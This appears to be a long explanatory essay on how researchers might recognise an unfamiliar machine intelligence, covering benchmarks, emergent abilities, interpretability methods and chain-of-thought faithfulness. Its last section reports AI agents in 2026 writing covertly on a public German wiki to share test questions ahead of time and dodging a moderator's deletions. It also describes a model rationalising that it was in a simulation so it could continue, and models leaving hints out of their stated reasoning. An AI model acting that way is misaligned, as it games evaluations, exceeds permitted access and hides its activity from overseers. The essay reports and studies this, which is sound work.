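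They illustrate this with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no change, yet the classifier gives it an absurd label. Critics have concluded that such a program never learned the category, but experiments published in 2019 by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggest that classifiers respond consistently to real features of the pictures that people cannot see. People fall for optical illusions too, and we don't normally take this as proof that they lack general intelligence.

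Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a system can fail bizarrely at one task and still have general intelligence, and that one excellent result, such as a high IQ score, doesn't show that it has broad abilities. Current language models can beat the human average on IQ tests. In people, a high score may go along with a wider set of abilities, but we can't assume that it does in a machine.

The case against a single scale is convincing when systems have different strengths, but less so when one system is better at everything. A third system that scored 95 in mathematics and 65 in planning would beat both A and B however the two subjects were weighted. One number also loses little information if abilities tend to rise and fall together. Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether this is true of people. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*,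 trace the argument from Charles Spearman's general factor of 1904 to Louis Thurstone's seven primary abilities of 1938, and then to theories that arrange general and specific abilities in a hierarchy. Finding out whether abilities also go together across AI systems requires measurements, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel's philosophical paper does not provide.

Their view could also make failure too easy to excuse, because each absurd mistake could be dismissed as another blind spot. They do treat intelligence as relative to a range of goals, so failure across most of that range would count against a system. But calling an intelligence "strange" predicts little by itself except uneven results, which a badly broken program would also produce. Anyone who claims to have found a strange intelligence should have to say in advance where it will succeed.

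Testers could report a profile of many abilities and tendencies instead of a single score, which would show the unevenness that an average hides. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) propose a profile that includes whether a system's confidence matches its accuracy and how easily a user can talk it out of a right answer. They want testers to keep generating new problems, since a model can learn the style of a fixed test. But someone still has to choose the profile's categories, and an ability that fits none of them would not appear in it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think testers are more likely to miss abilities in this way the stranger the intelligence is.

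### The dispute over sudden abilities

A sudden jump in ability might seem better evidence that something new has appeared, because people could notice it without first deciding what intelligence is. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected apparent examples and plotted models' scores against the computing power used to train them. On many tasks, models did no better than chance over a wide range of sizes, and then larger ones did much better. The list of such abilities eventually reached 137, according to *Emergence* (2025).

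One case shows how easily experts can take a model's failure as final. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (numbers set during training), did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that its basic design or training method might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the design change that GPT-3's developers had recommended.

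*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps came from the scoring. Many of the tests gave credit only if every part of an answer was right. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The model gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

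| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Average number right out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model improves a great deal, but its exact-match score reaches only 11%. A rise from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 25 percentage points to the score. On a graph of exact-match scores, the ability seems to appear suddenly, although the middle column rises steadily.

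Small tests make this worse. A model with p of 0.5 has roughly a four in five chance of getting no questions right on a 200-question test, even though it has learned half of what it needs. Schaeffer and colleagues found that claimed emergent abilities could disappear with better statistics as well as with different metrics.

The same reasoning makes one of the best-known examples look less dramatic. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) describe results on three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If each answer had three digits and the models' errors on each digit were independent, the models would have got a single digit right about 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. The rise from 43% to 93% is still large, but the last model was also more than thirteen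 times the size of the one before it.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, warning that exact-match scoring might disguise gradual gains. On six tasks, they also measured the probability that models gave to the right answer. This probability rose with size among small models, while their ordinary scores stayed near chance. But the researchers considered this explanation incomplete, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where a model picks from a set of options and no answer can be partly right. They also could not use the smoother measure to predict the model size at which the ordinary score would rise.

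Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there was no evidence of the whole being greater than the sum of its parts. Other scientists told Quanta Magazine in 2024 that the work did not fully dispel the notion of emergence. *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes it as contested whether these abilities appear suddenly.

Later experiments suggest that some jumps are real but partly a matter of luck. Training begins from random weights, so two models of the same size, trained on the same data, can turn out differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly from different random starts. On some tasks the results fell into two groups, depending on whether the model had mastered the task. The chance that a model would master it changed gradually with size, but someone who trained only one model of each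 size could see a sudden jump, at a size that depended on luck. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with continuous measures, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot fully explain the jumps.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes something similar within a single training run. The study used models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each size. Abilities appeared abruptly, at unpredictable times, when a model learned which earlier words to draw on for a task. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports discontinuous changes that do not depend on pass-or-fail scoring. Both papers studied very small models, and it isn't clear how often the same thing happens in the largest ones, which companies can seldom afford to train ten times.

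To check a claim that a model has suddenly gained a new ability, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends changing the metric, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompt, and looking for a change in the mechanism that produces the answers. Internal signs of learning can appear before scores rise. Varying the prompt matters because a larger model may simply be better at working out from a few examples what the tester wants.

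Krakauer and colleagues think both sides are wrong to focus on sudden jumps in ability. In physics, emergence means that a simpler description becomes available at a higher level. For example, an engineer can use water's mass and pressure to predict its flow without tracking any molecules. A jump is neither necessary for emergence in this sense nor enough to establish it. A computer program may do nothing useful until someone adds the last line, but we would not call that emergence. Krakauer and colleagues would call a language model's ability emergent only if researchers could show that the model had formed a compact internal description and was using it to perform the task. They found suggestive cases but none they considered conclusive.

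They also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator has many capabilities but no intelligence, because it cannot notice that two of its procedures are alike and adapt one to a new purpose. They say human intelligence does "more with less" by solving many problems with few ideas and little energy. They see no proof that language models do this.

Their demand for internal evidence seems right, because test scores alone cannot show how a model got its answers. Their requirement that it use resources efficiently is more doubtful for an unfamiliar intelligence. Legg and Hutter's rat example suggests that we do not ordinarily judge intelligence by the resources it consumes. This standard would exclude a machine that solved a wide range of new problems by some vast and wasteful process, even though such a machine might be what we were looking for.

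With a smoother measure, researchers might have predicted an ability before it appeared, but only if they had already thought to test for it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the full range of tasks a language model can perform.

### One model, two scores

Even a well-designed test may not make clear what it measures. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's original puzzles, is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so players have to explore to discover the goal. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, no leading AI model scored above 1%.

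On 3 September 2026 the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with another harness, which used features OpenAI had designed to manage the text a model works from.

In a long game, a model needs to keep track of what it has already tried. If the standard harness handled this badly, the lower score might understate Astra's ability, just as a memory test that required speech would understate a jay's memory. If the other harness did some of the work for the model, the higher score might reflect the model and harness together. Researchers cannot tell from the two scores alone whether either explanation is right. They would have to switch individual harness features on and off, and preferably try equivalent features with other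 companies' models.

OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that the benchmark can no longer measure improvement. The ARC Prize Foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to use when comparing models, and said it was not claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI at least as capable as people at most intellectual tasks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims made for such systems, disputed that Astra was AGI, according to *AGI has arrived* (Expansión, 2026).

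Even the lower score was a very large change from March. It is good evidence that Astra, in a suitable harness, can work out unfamiliar games. It is much weaker evidence about whether Astra does so in a new way, since people can solve the same games.

### Has general AI arrived?

Well before Astra, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that language models already had general intelligence by reasonable standards. They pointed to the breadth of what the models could do. They also argued that general intelligence doesn't have to resemble human intelligence or be perfect, since no person is good at everything.

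Others think breadth of performance is the wrong standard. Krakauer and colleagues had already argued that a collection of capabilities, however large, is not intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that definitions based on performance may be so lenient that existing systems meet them trivially, while Chollet's may be too strict. On that view, people should settle on a definition before arguing about whether a system meets it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would go further, because they think generality is a matter of degree along many dimensions, with no natural point at which a system becomes generally intelligent.

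Much of this disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same test results. It is also about a different question from whether a new kind of intelligence has appeared. A machine could match people at most tasks without being a new kind of intelligence, if its methods were much like theirs. A machine that thought in a way nobody had met before could also be useless at most human work.

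### What a positive result is worth

Suppose researchers had a test for a new kind of intelligence that detected 90% of real cases and gave a false alarm in 5% of the others. If 1% of the systems they examined had such an intelligence, only about 15% of the positive results would be correct, because false alarms from the other 99% would outnumber the real detections. These numbers are invented, but the rarer real cases are, the larger the share of false alarms among a test's positive results.

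Suppose 100 of 10,000 systems are real cases, and a test detects 90 of them but wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 585 positive results, or about 15%, would be correct. Negative results would be much more reliable, since only about one in a thousand would be a missed case. If real cases were ten times rarer and the test's error rates stayed the same, only about 2% of positive results would be correct.

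A second positive result, from a test with the same error rates, would raise the chance from 15% to about 77%, but only if the two tests go wrong for unrelated reasons. If both give false alarms whenever a model has memorised something similar to the test, the second result adds very little, and so would further positive results from tests with the same flaw.

Nobody knows any of these numbers. Doctors can estimate how often a test for a disease goes wrong by trying it on patients whose condition they have established in some other way. Researchers have no confirmed cases of a new machine intelligence, so they can't estimate how often a test would miss one. They could estimate how often it would give a false alarm by running it on simple programs and on systems whose workings they understand well.

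### A scale of confidence

Astrobiologists also have to judge evidence for something that has never been confirmed. *Call for a framework for reporting evidence for life beyond Earth* (Green, Hoehler and colleagues, 2021) proposed a seven-level scale so that scientists could report an interesting signal without having to claim they had found either life or nothing. The levels could be adapted to machine intelligence roughly as follows.

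| Level | Life beyond Earth | A new machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect a possible signal of life | Record behaviour that the developers neither designed nor predicted |
| 2 | Rule out contamination | Rule out leaked answers, instructions in the harness and human steering |
| 3 | Show that life could produce the signal in that environment | Say what the intelligence is supposed to be, and show that it would produce this behaviour |
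| 4 | Rule out known non-biological sources | Rule out memorised text, software faults, chance and familiar abilities |
| 5 | Find a second, independent signal | Find another kind of evidence, such as evidence from inside the model |
| 6 | Rule out other explanations that scientists propose after the announcement | Do the same for explanations from outside critics |
| 7 | Confirm predictions about the life through independent follow-up | Have outsiders confirm predictions about how the system will behave in new situations |

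The scale does not rely on elimination alone. Someone who had ruled out every known alternative would only have reached level 4.

Contamination would be a harder problem for machines than the table suggests. Language models are trained on much science fiction about strange machine minds, so a transcript of one sounding like such a mind is weak evidence even for level 1. The gap between Astra's two scores also belongs at level 2, because it is unclear how much the harness contributed.

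Level 3 is probably the hardest. Astrobiologists have only one example of life, but they know its chemistry in detail and can work out what gases it would release on another planet. Researchers have no comparable theory of unfamiliar intelligence, but they could begin with narrower claims. For example, if they suspected that a system was using an alien concept, they could predict that it would sort new cases correctly where the best human categories failed. They would need to write down the prediction before seeing the results, then check the sorting against an outcome, such as which patients later fell ill.

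Anyone who has a model's checkpoint and its harness can rerun an episode many times, changing one thing at a time. Astronomers lack this advantage because they cannot rerun a planet's history without the volcanoes. If the company has deleted the checkpoint or the harness, a claim may stay at level 1 however good the transcript is.

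## Could looking inside a model reveal an unfamiliar intelligence?

Developers can read every number inside a model they have trained, but they can learn very little from the numbers alone. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a woman called Lucie whose bank refuses her a mortgage because an AI system gave her a credit score of 550. The system has ten layers of 128 artificial neurons, with about 150,000 connections between them, and the bank lets her watch the whole calculation. She points to a number in the middle, 13,483, and asks what it means. The bank says it means nothing by itself and is only one step in a long procedure.

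*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls interpretability a strange science because researchers know every detail of the models they study and can repeat any experiment exactly, yet still do not understand them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that the gap between what models do and people's understanding of how they do it may widen as models grow.

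Evidence from inside a model could show how it reached an answer. But researchers use tools that rely on human concepts, so they may mostly find what people can already name.

### How the main methods work

A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through many layers, each of which changes it. The activations change with the input, while the model's weights stay the same.

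A probe tests whether activations contain a particular piece of information. For example, to find out whether a model distinguishes true statements from false ones, researchers collect statements, label each as true or false, run them through the model and record the activations at one layer. Then they train a very simple program to predict the labels from the activations, and test it on new statements. Because people have to choose the labels first, a probe cannot find a distinction that nobody has thought of.

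A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's stricter account of when a pattern of activations represents something. The pattern must carry the information, and removing that information must make the model worse at its task. Researchers must also be able to make the model misrepresent things. If they copy the pattern for "true" into the activations for a false statement, the model should become more likely to treat the statement as true.

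Sparse autoencoders need no labels. They address the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because a model can pack in more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

- x is the list of activations at one layer.
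- Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature.
- Each f is how strongly that feature is present. For any one input, nearly all of them are zero.

Training adjusts the dictionary so that the sum stays close to x while using few features. Researchers, or another language model, then read the passages in which a feature is strongest and name it after what they have in common. If the passages all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, the feature gets that name.

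Human concepts therefore seem to come in only at the end, when the features are named. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses the method has already accepted a theory that few features are active at once and that they combine by addition. Some known concepts do not fit this theory well. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If a model stored an unfamiliar concept in a complicated shape, a sparse autoencoder might break it into dozens of fragments, which researchers could easily mistake for noise.

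Circuit tracing follows a model's steps from a prompt to an answer. Researchers choose a prompt, replace parts of the model with features trained to imitate them, and calculate how strongly each feature influences the others. They drop the weak influences and group similar features until they have a diagram small enough to read. To check the diagram, they change a feature in the original model and see whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

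In an example Anthropic published in 2025, its model Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered Austin. When the researchers swapped in the features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model went through an intermediate step, though anyone could have guessed that step from the question. A diagram covers only the prompt that someone chose, and people tend to choose prompts whose answers they can follow.

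### Concepts with no translation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use sets to describe the problem. C_M is the set of concepts a machine uses, and C_H is the set its human interpreter understands. C_M \ C_H is the set of concepts that the machine uses but the interpreter does not understand. Alien concepts, C_A, are the concepts in this last set that cannot be translated.

C_M \ C_H can therefore be large even if C_A is empty, because people might learn everything in C_M \ C_H with enough effort and good explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hope that people could do so the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Under its strong form, people can understand everything that matters to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligences, given enough time and tools such as external memory. Under the weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability can succeed only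 if at least the weak form is true, but they offer no argument that it is, and leave a precise statement and a proof to others.

Pierucci and colleagues take the opposite possibility seriously in *Xeno-Interpretability*. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments and no discovery of an alien concept. It divides the distinctions that a model represents and uses (M) into those that people can adequately relate to human concepts (H) and the rest (X). X corresponds to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's C_A, because H includes anything people could come to understand.

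Their formal argument is about how many distinctions are possible, where a distinction is any way of sorting a model's internal states into two groups. Ten states allow 2^10, or 1,024, distinctions, and 300 states allow about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If there are infinitely many states, there are more distinctions than finite descriptions, so some distinctions have no finite description. A real computer has finitely many states, so someone could describe any distinction by listing the states in each group, but the list could be far too long to use.

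This does not show that a model has alien concepts. People could sort the positions of a swinging pendulum in just as many indescribable ways, which is no reason to think a pendulum has alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a model doesn't use most of these distinctions, and that only experiments could show whether it uses any that people lack. They also expect a large overlap with human concepts, because language models learn mainly from human writing.

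Interpretability researchers keep finding familiar concepts in models, such as sentiment, location and refusal, but Pierucci and colleagues make the good point that researchers have mostly searched for familiar concepts. The absence of strange concepts from the literature may therefore reflect where people have looked. Pierucci and colleagues compare this absence to Enrico Fermi's question about why we see no sign of extraterrestrials.

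They propose to search in a different order. Researchers would start with an internal pattern that recurs across many prompts, without asking what it means. They would alter the pattern and check whether this changed the model's output in a specific and repeatable way, compared with random alterations of the same size. They would then repeat the test on new data, using a procedure fixed in advance, and try to describe the pattern only afterwards. The pattern would be a candidate for X if it remained stable and had reliable effects while the descriptions stayed weak or kept changing.

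There is some precedent for mapping a structure before anyone can name its parts. Pierucci and colleagues cite the Principal Odor Map, a learned arrangement of smells that predicts sensory, brain and behavioural responses to them in distantly related animal species.

The last step of the proposed search is much weaker than the others. A pattern might be hard to describe because it is alien, because nobody has thought of the right description yet, or because the method has mixed several ordinary concepts together. One of the paper's hypothetical examples is a pattern that makes words far apart in a text more likely to share a letter, which is odd but easy to describe. Another is whatever lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A model represents concepts as lists of numbers, and any two such lists have a halfway point, so this one would be interesting only if a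 model used it.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Researchers have had some success with concepts that machines have and humans lack but can learn. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

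AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared its activations along the continuation it preferred with those along continuations it rejected, and looked for a simple pattern that was consistently stronger in the preferred one. Such a pattern might be the reason for the choice. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts they found would be ones it had learned late in training.

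They then filtered out concepts that weren't teachable, which they tested by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified a concept and testing it on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. To find which of the rest were new to people, they took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from top-level human games, and kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from AlphaZero's positions. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

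Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. There were four puzzles per concept at each stage, so the published percentages correspond to these numbers:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
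| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All of them improved, but the fourth did so by only one puzzle, and the first accounted for nearly half of the total gain. The two sets of puzzles may also have differed in difficulty. When the researchers taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, they checked that training on random positions helped it less. They did not make the same comparison for the grandmasters, who might have improved partly by getting used to AlphaZero's style.

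The players' comments make the result more convincing. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward just to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. The pawn move left a weakness that made a later queen sacrifice possible. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the idea clever and explained why it worked. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before, and two of four afterwards.

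Another concept involved valuing space over captured pieces. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle based on this concept but missed it in a later one. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept may be hard to learn or may need more examples. Four examples are too few to show that the concept is alien.

The study gives Explanatory Optimism some support in one small domain. It also shows that researchers can find an unfamiliar idea inside a machine without naming it first. But in chess they had centuries of human play to compare with and a program whose superiority nobody disputed, so if a grandmaster disagreed with AlphaZero, AlphaZero was probably right. Researchers would lack these advantages elsewhere. For example, if a language model draws a distinction that experts find pointless, it is much harder to tell whether the model or the experts are mistaken.

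### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, a newer method that looks for internal patterns a language model could express. It measures how activations affect the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). If a pattern generally makes a certain word more likely later on, the model could use that word, even if it never does. The researchers call the set of such patterns J-space.

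According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude can use a pattern in J-space for many purposes. For example, once the pattern for France is active, Claude can use it to retrieve the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its more advanced reasoning abilities. Most of what Claude does, including producing fluent and grammatical speech, does not involve J-space.

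The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of the human brain, in which a small part of the brain's information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought while most processing stays out of reach. Anthropic invited two of the scientists who developed the theory, Dehaene and Naccache, to comment. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), places J-space in a band of the model's middle layers. It grew out of several rounds of discussion with one of the Anthropic researchers, and the team was still revising its own report partly in response, so the commentary is not a fully independent check. *J-Space*, an explanatory article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an openly available model and adds that the findings do not establish whether Claude has experiences.

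The Jacobian lens identifies patterns inside a model by the words they lead to, so it would miss a concept for which there is no word. It is most useful for recognising an unfamiliar intelligence because it shows which patterns the model can easily express. Researchers could then concentrate on influential patterns that the model cannot easily express.

Natural language autoencoders, another 2026 method that Pierucci and colleagues describe, could help measure how much a description in ordinary language leaves out. One part of the system describes a model's activations in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The worse the reconstruction, the more the description has left out. The missing information would include any alien concepts, but also random noise and everything that a better description could have captured.

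### A sudden change, explained afterwards

A 2023 study showed that researchers could find out what was happening inside a model before its behaviour changed, but only after they had worked out what to look for.

Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small networks to add numbers on a loop, as people do with hours on a clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a loop of 113 numbers, on which 55 + 71 makes 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The networks soon got every sum in their training set right by memorising the answers, but did badly on sums they had not seen. Much later in training, they suddenly became good at new sums too, which is known as grokking.

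When the researchers took the finished network apart, they found that it had learned trigonometry. It turned each number into an angle and added the angles. On a loop of 113 numbers, each step is about 3.19 degrees, so 55 becomes about 175 degrees and 71 about 226. Their sum is about 401 degrees, which is a full turn plus 41 degrees, or 13 steps. The network worked with the sines and cosines of the angles, using identities such as

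cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

It did this for several sizes of step at once, known as key frequencies.

Nobody had taught the network this method, and few people would choose it for adding whole numbers, but anyone who knows some trigonometry can follow it. Other networks solve the same problem in another way. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two algorithms, known as Clock and Pizza, and calls the second unfamiliar but interpretable. Both are small examples of a machine using a method that people had not expected but could understand.

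Knowing the algorithm allowed Nanda and colleagues to look back over the network's training. They measured its errors in two ways. Keeping only the key frequencies showed how well the general method worked on its own, and removing only those frequencies showed how well the network did without them. Both measures changed steadily before the network suddenly got better at new sums. The network had first memorised answers, then built the general method alongside them, and finally cleared the memorised answers away. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) explain in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the jump came only in this last phase because the memorised answers had been interfering with the general method.

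Someone watching the first such network could not have used either measure, because both require the key frequencies, which the researchers knew only from the finished algorithm. Researchers who wanted to follow any other new mechanism in particular would face the same difficulty. They would have an advantage the second time, much as people recognised trick playing cards faster after seeing one. Even then, a measure designed for the Clock algorithm might mislead them about a network learning Pizza.

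Researchers can notice a change in a model more easily than they can identify it. Barez and colleagues cover more general measures, such as the local learning coefficient, which roughly estimates how complex a solution the network has settled on. A sudden change in it could alert researchers to a reorganisation they did not yet understand, though many such changes would probably turn out to be uninteresting. They could work out the mechanism later and trace its history through checkpoints saved during training. Nanda and colleagues could retrain their tiny networks, but retraining the largest models would be far too expensive, so the saved checkpoints would be essential.

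None of this would help with emergent behaviour that appears while a model is in use. The model's weights usually stay fixed during use, but a new harness or interaction with different agents may be enough to change its behaviour.

### How much the methods explain

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the source of the Dallas example, reports that its diagrams gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful diagrams showed only part of what the model was doing. If a model used an alien concept, the prompts that involved it would presumably be among the other three quarters, along with those on which the method failed for ordinary reasons.

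Sparse autoencoders have had disappointing results too. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that they were worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, especially when the requests differed from the training examples. The team decided to give them lower priority. The same year, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data from different random starts, and in one case only about 30% of the features matched. Pierucci and colleagues cite a study by Menon and others in which features seemed to match something meaningful in the input but had little effect on what the model did. A strange feature may therefore reflect the autoencoder more than the model. To count as evidence of an alien concept, it should at least reappear when the autoencoder is trained from a different random start, and altering it should change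 the model's behaviour.

In reply, Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that the negative results came from testing sparse autoencoders on the wrong task. Someone who already knows which concept they want can label examples and train a probe. Sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering concepts that nobody has specified. This is a fair defence, and discovery is the task that matters for unfamiliar intelligence, but it is also where success is hardest to check.

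A study of a computer chip shows why interpretations of a system's inner workings need checking. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular methods of analysing brain data to a classic microprocessor that engineers already understood completely. In a simulation of the chip running old video games, they disabled transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped only one game from working. These transistors carried out simple operations that weren't specific to any game, but a neuroscientist who found the same pattern in a brain might have concluded that one was dedicated to *Donkey Kong*. The methods found plenty of structure in the data but did not reveal how the chip processed information.

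Interpretability researchers often point out that they can observe and alter a model far more precisely than neuroscientists can a brain, but this doesn't answer Jonas and Kording, who also had perfect access to their chip. The modular-addition study is a better answer, because the researchers found an algorithm that accounted for the network's behaviour and could confirm it by removing parts of the computation and measuring the effect. But the network was tiny and trained on a single task, and nobody has explained a large language model so fully.

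Many researchers now aim for less than complete understanding of a model. Barez and colleagues distinguish an ambitious approach, which seeks complete understanding, from a pragmatic one, which judges methods by whether they help with particular safety tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that how precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose. A rough explanation might be enough to steer a model away from a known danger, but it is less likely to be enough for recognising a new kind of intelligence, which could lie in the details the explanation ignores.

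### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

Reading a model's chain of thought is far easier than analysing its activations, but the text may not describe the reasoning that produced the answer.

Anthropic's circuit tracing found an unfamiliar method of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the total while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, it gave the method taught in schools of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. It had learned to add and to explain addition separately. Someone who read only the answer and the explanation would have missed the unfamiliar method.

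In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

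These results may make written reasoning look less informative than it is. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for distinguishing reasoning text that justifies an answer after the fact from text the model needs to reach the answer. On a hard enough problem, the model has to use the text as working memory, so the text will contain at least some of the real steps. There is also evidence that the text affects what models do. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they had written that they might be being tested, and more when researchers removed such remarks.

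Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic investigated Claude models that had reached real outside systems. One of them examined its surroundings and concluded that it was inside a simulated copy of the entire internet, although most of the evidence available to it indicated that it was on the real one. Anthropic described this as biased reasoning towards a conclusion that would let the model continue its task. According to Pierucci and colleagues, an analysis of the models' internal states gave weak evidence that some of their statements were more confident than those states warranted, or inconsistent with them. This is consistent with OpenAI's report that it can rely on written reasoning less than before.

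Even a completely faithful chain of thought would be limited here, because models write it mostly in human language. If a model used an alien concept, its chain of thought could at best give examples of the concept or describe what it resembled.

### Several models at once

All these methods examine one model at a time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that explanations of a single model may not account for a system of many agents, just as studying one bird may not explain how a flock moves.

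Unfamiliar concepts may also be likely to develop in groups of agents. Training on human text keeps a language model close to human ideas, but agents that train together have a reason to communicate in whatever way works best for them. Pierucci and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents developed a code that let them do a task almost perfectly but that people found hard to interpret. In another, agents that had first learned human language drifted away from it once they were rewarded only for success at a task that did not depend on language. A private code may express ordinary ideas, so neither experiment shows that the agents had alien concepts. To find out, researchers would need to record both the messages and the activations of the agents that received them.

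## Did anyone recognise the unplanned agent groups of 2026 as they formed?

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing began leaving messages for one another in places nobody had meant them to write. One group used a public German website, and another used a piece of OpenAI's internal software. Several people noticed odd activity at the time but mostly took it for something more familiar.

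### The German wiki

DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language site about programming that anyone can edit. People had edited it only 20 times in the previous decade. According to collusion.wiki, where outside researchers later published their findings, AI agents first posted lists of links there on 24 May. The agents had tried to edit another wiki as early as 11 May.

The agents seem to have been doing a timed web-research task. Each had to answer a series of questions, usually five. One agent had nearly 16 minutes for the first question, a break of about 43 minutes, and then about a minute for each later question. An agent that knew the later questions in advance could look up the answers during the break. Many agents had the same questions, so those that had finished could share them with the others. The researchers believe that OpenAI meant the agents to read the web but not to write on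 it.

On 16 June the agents began exchanging many messages, and over the next seven days they made about 13,000 edits. That month a moderator started deleting their pages. On 19 June one agent wrote that the deletions seemed to be going through the site alphabetically, and named a backup page near the end of the alphabet. The moderator had noticed the anomaly but had apparently classified it as spam, which was reasonable because a flood of unwanted pages on an abandoned wiki usually is spam.

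On 21 June, people using internet addresses registered to OpenAI visited the pages for the first time. The agents had posted on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped on 22 June, apart from some edits on 1 and 2 July.

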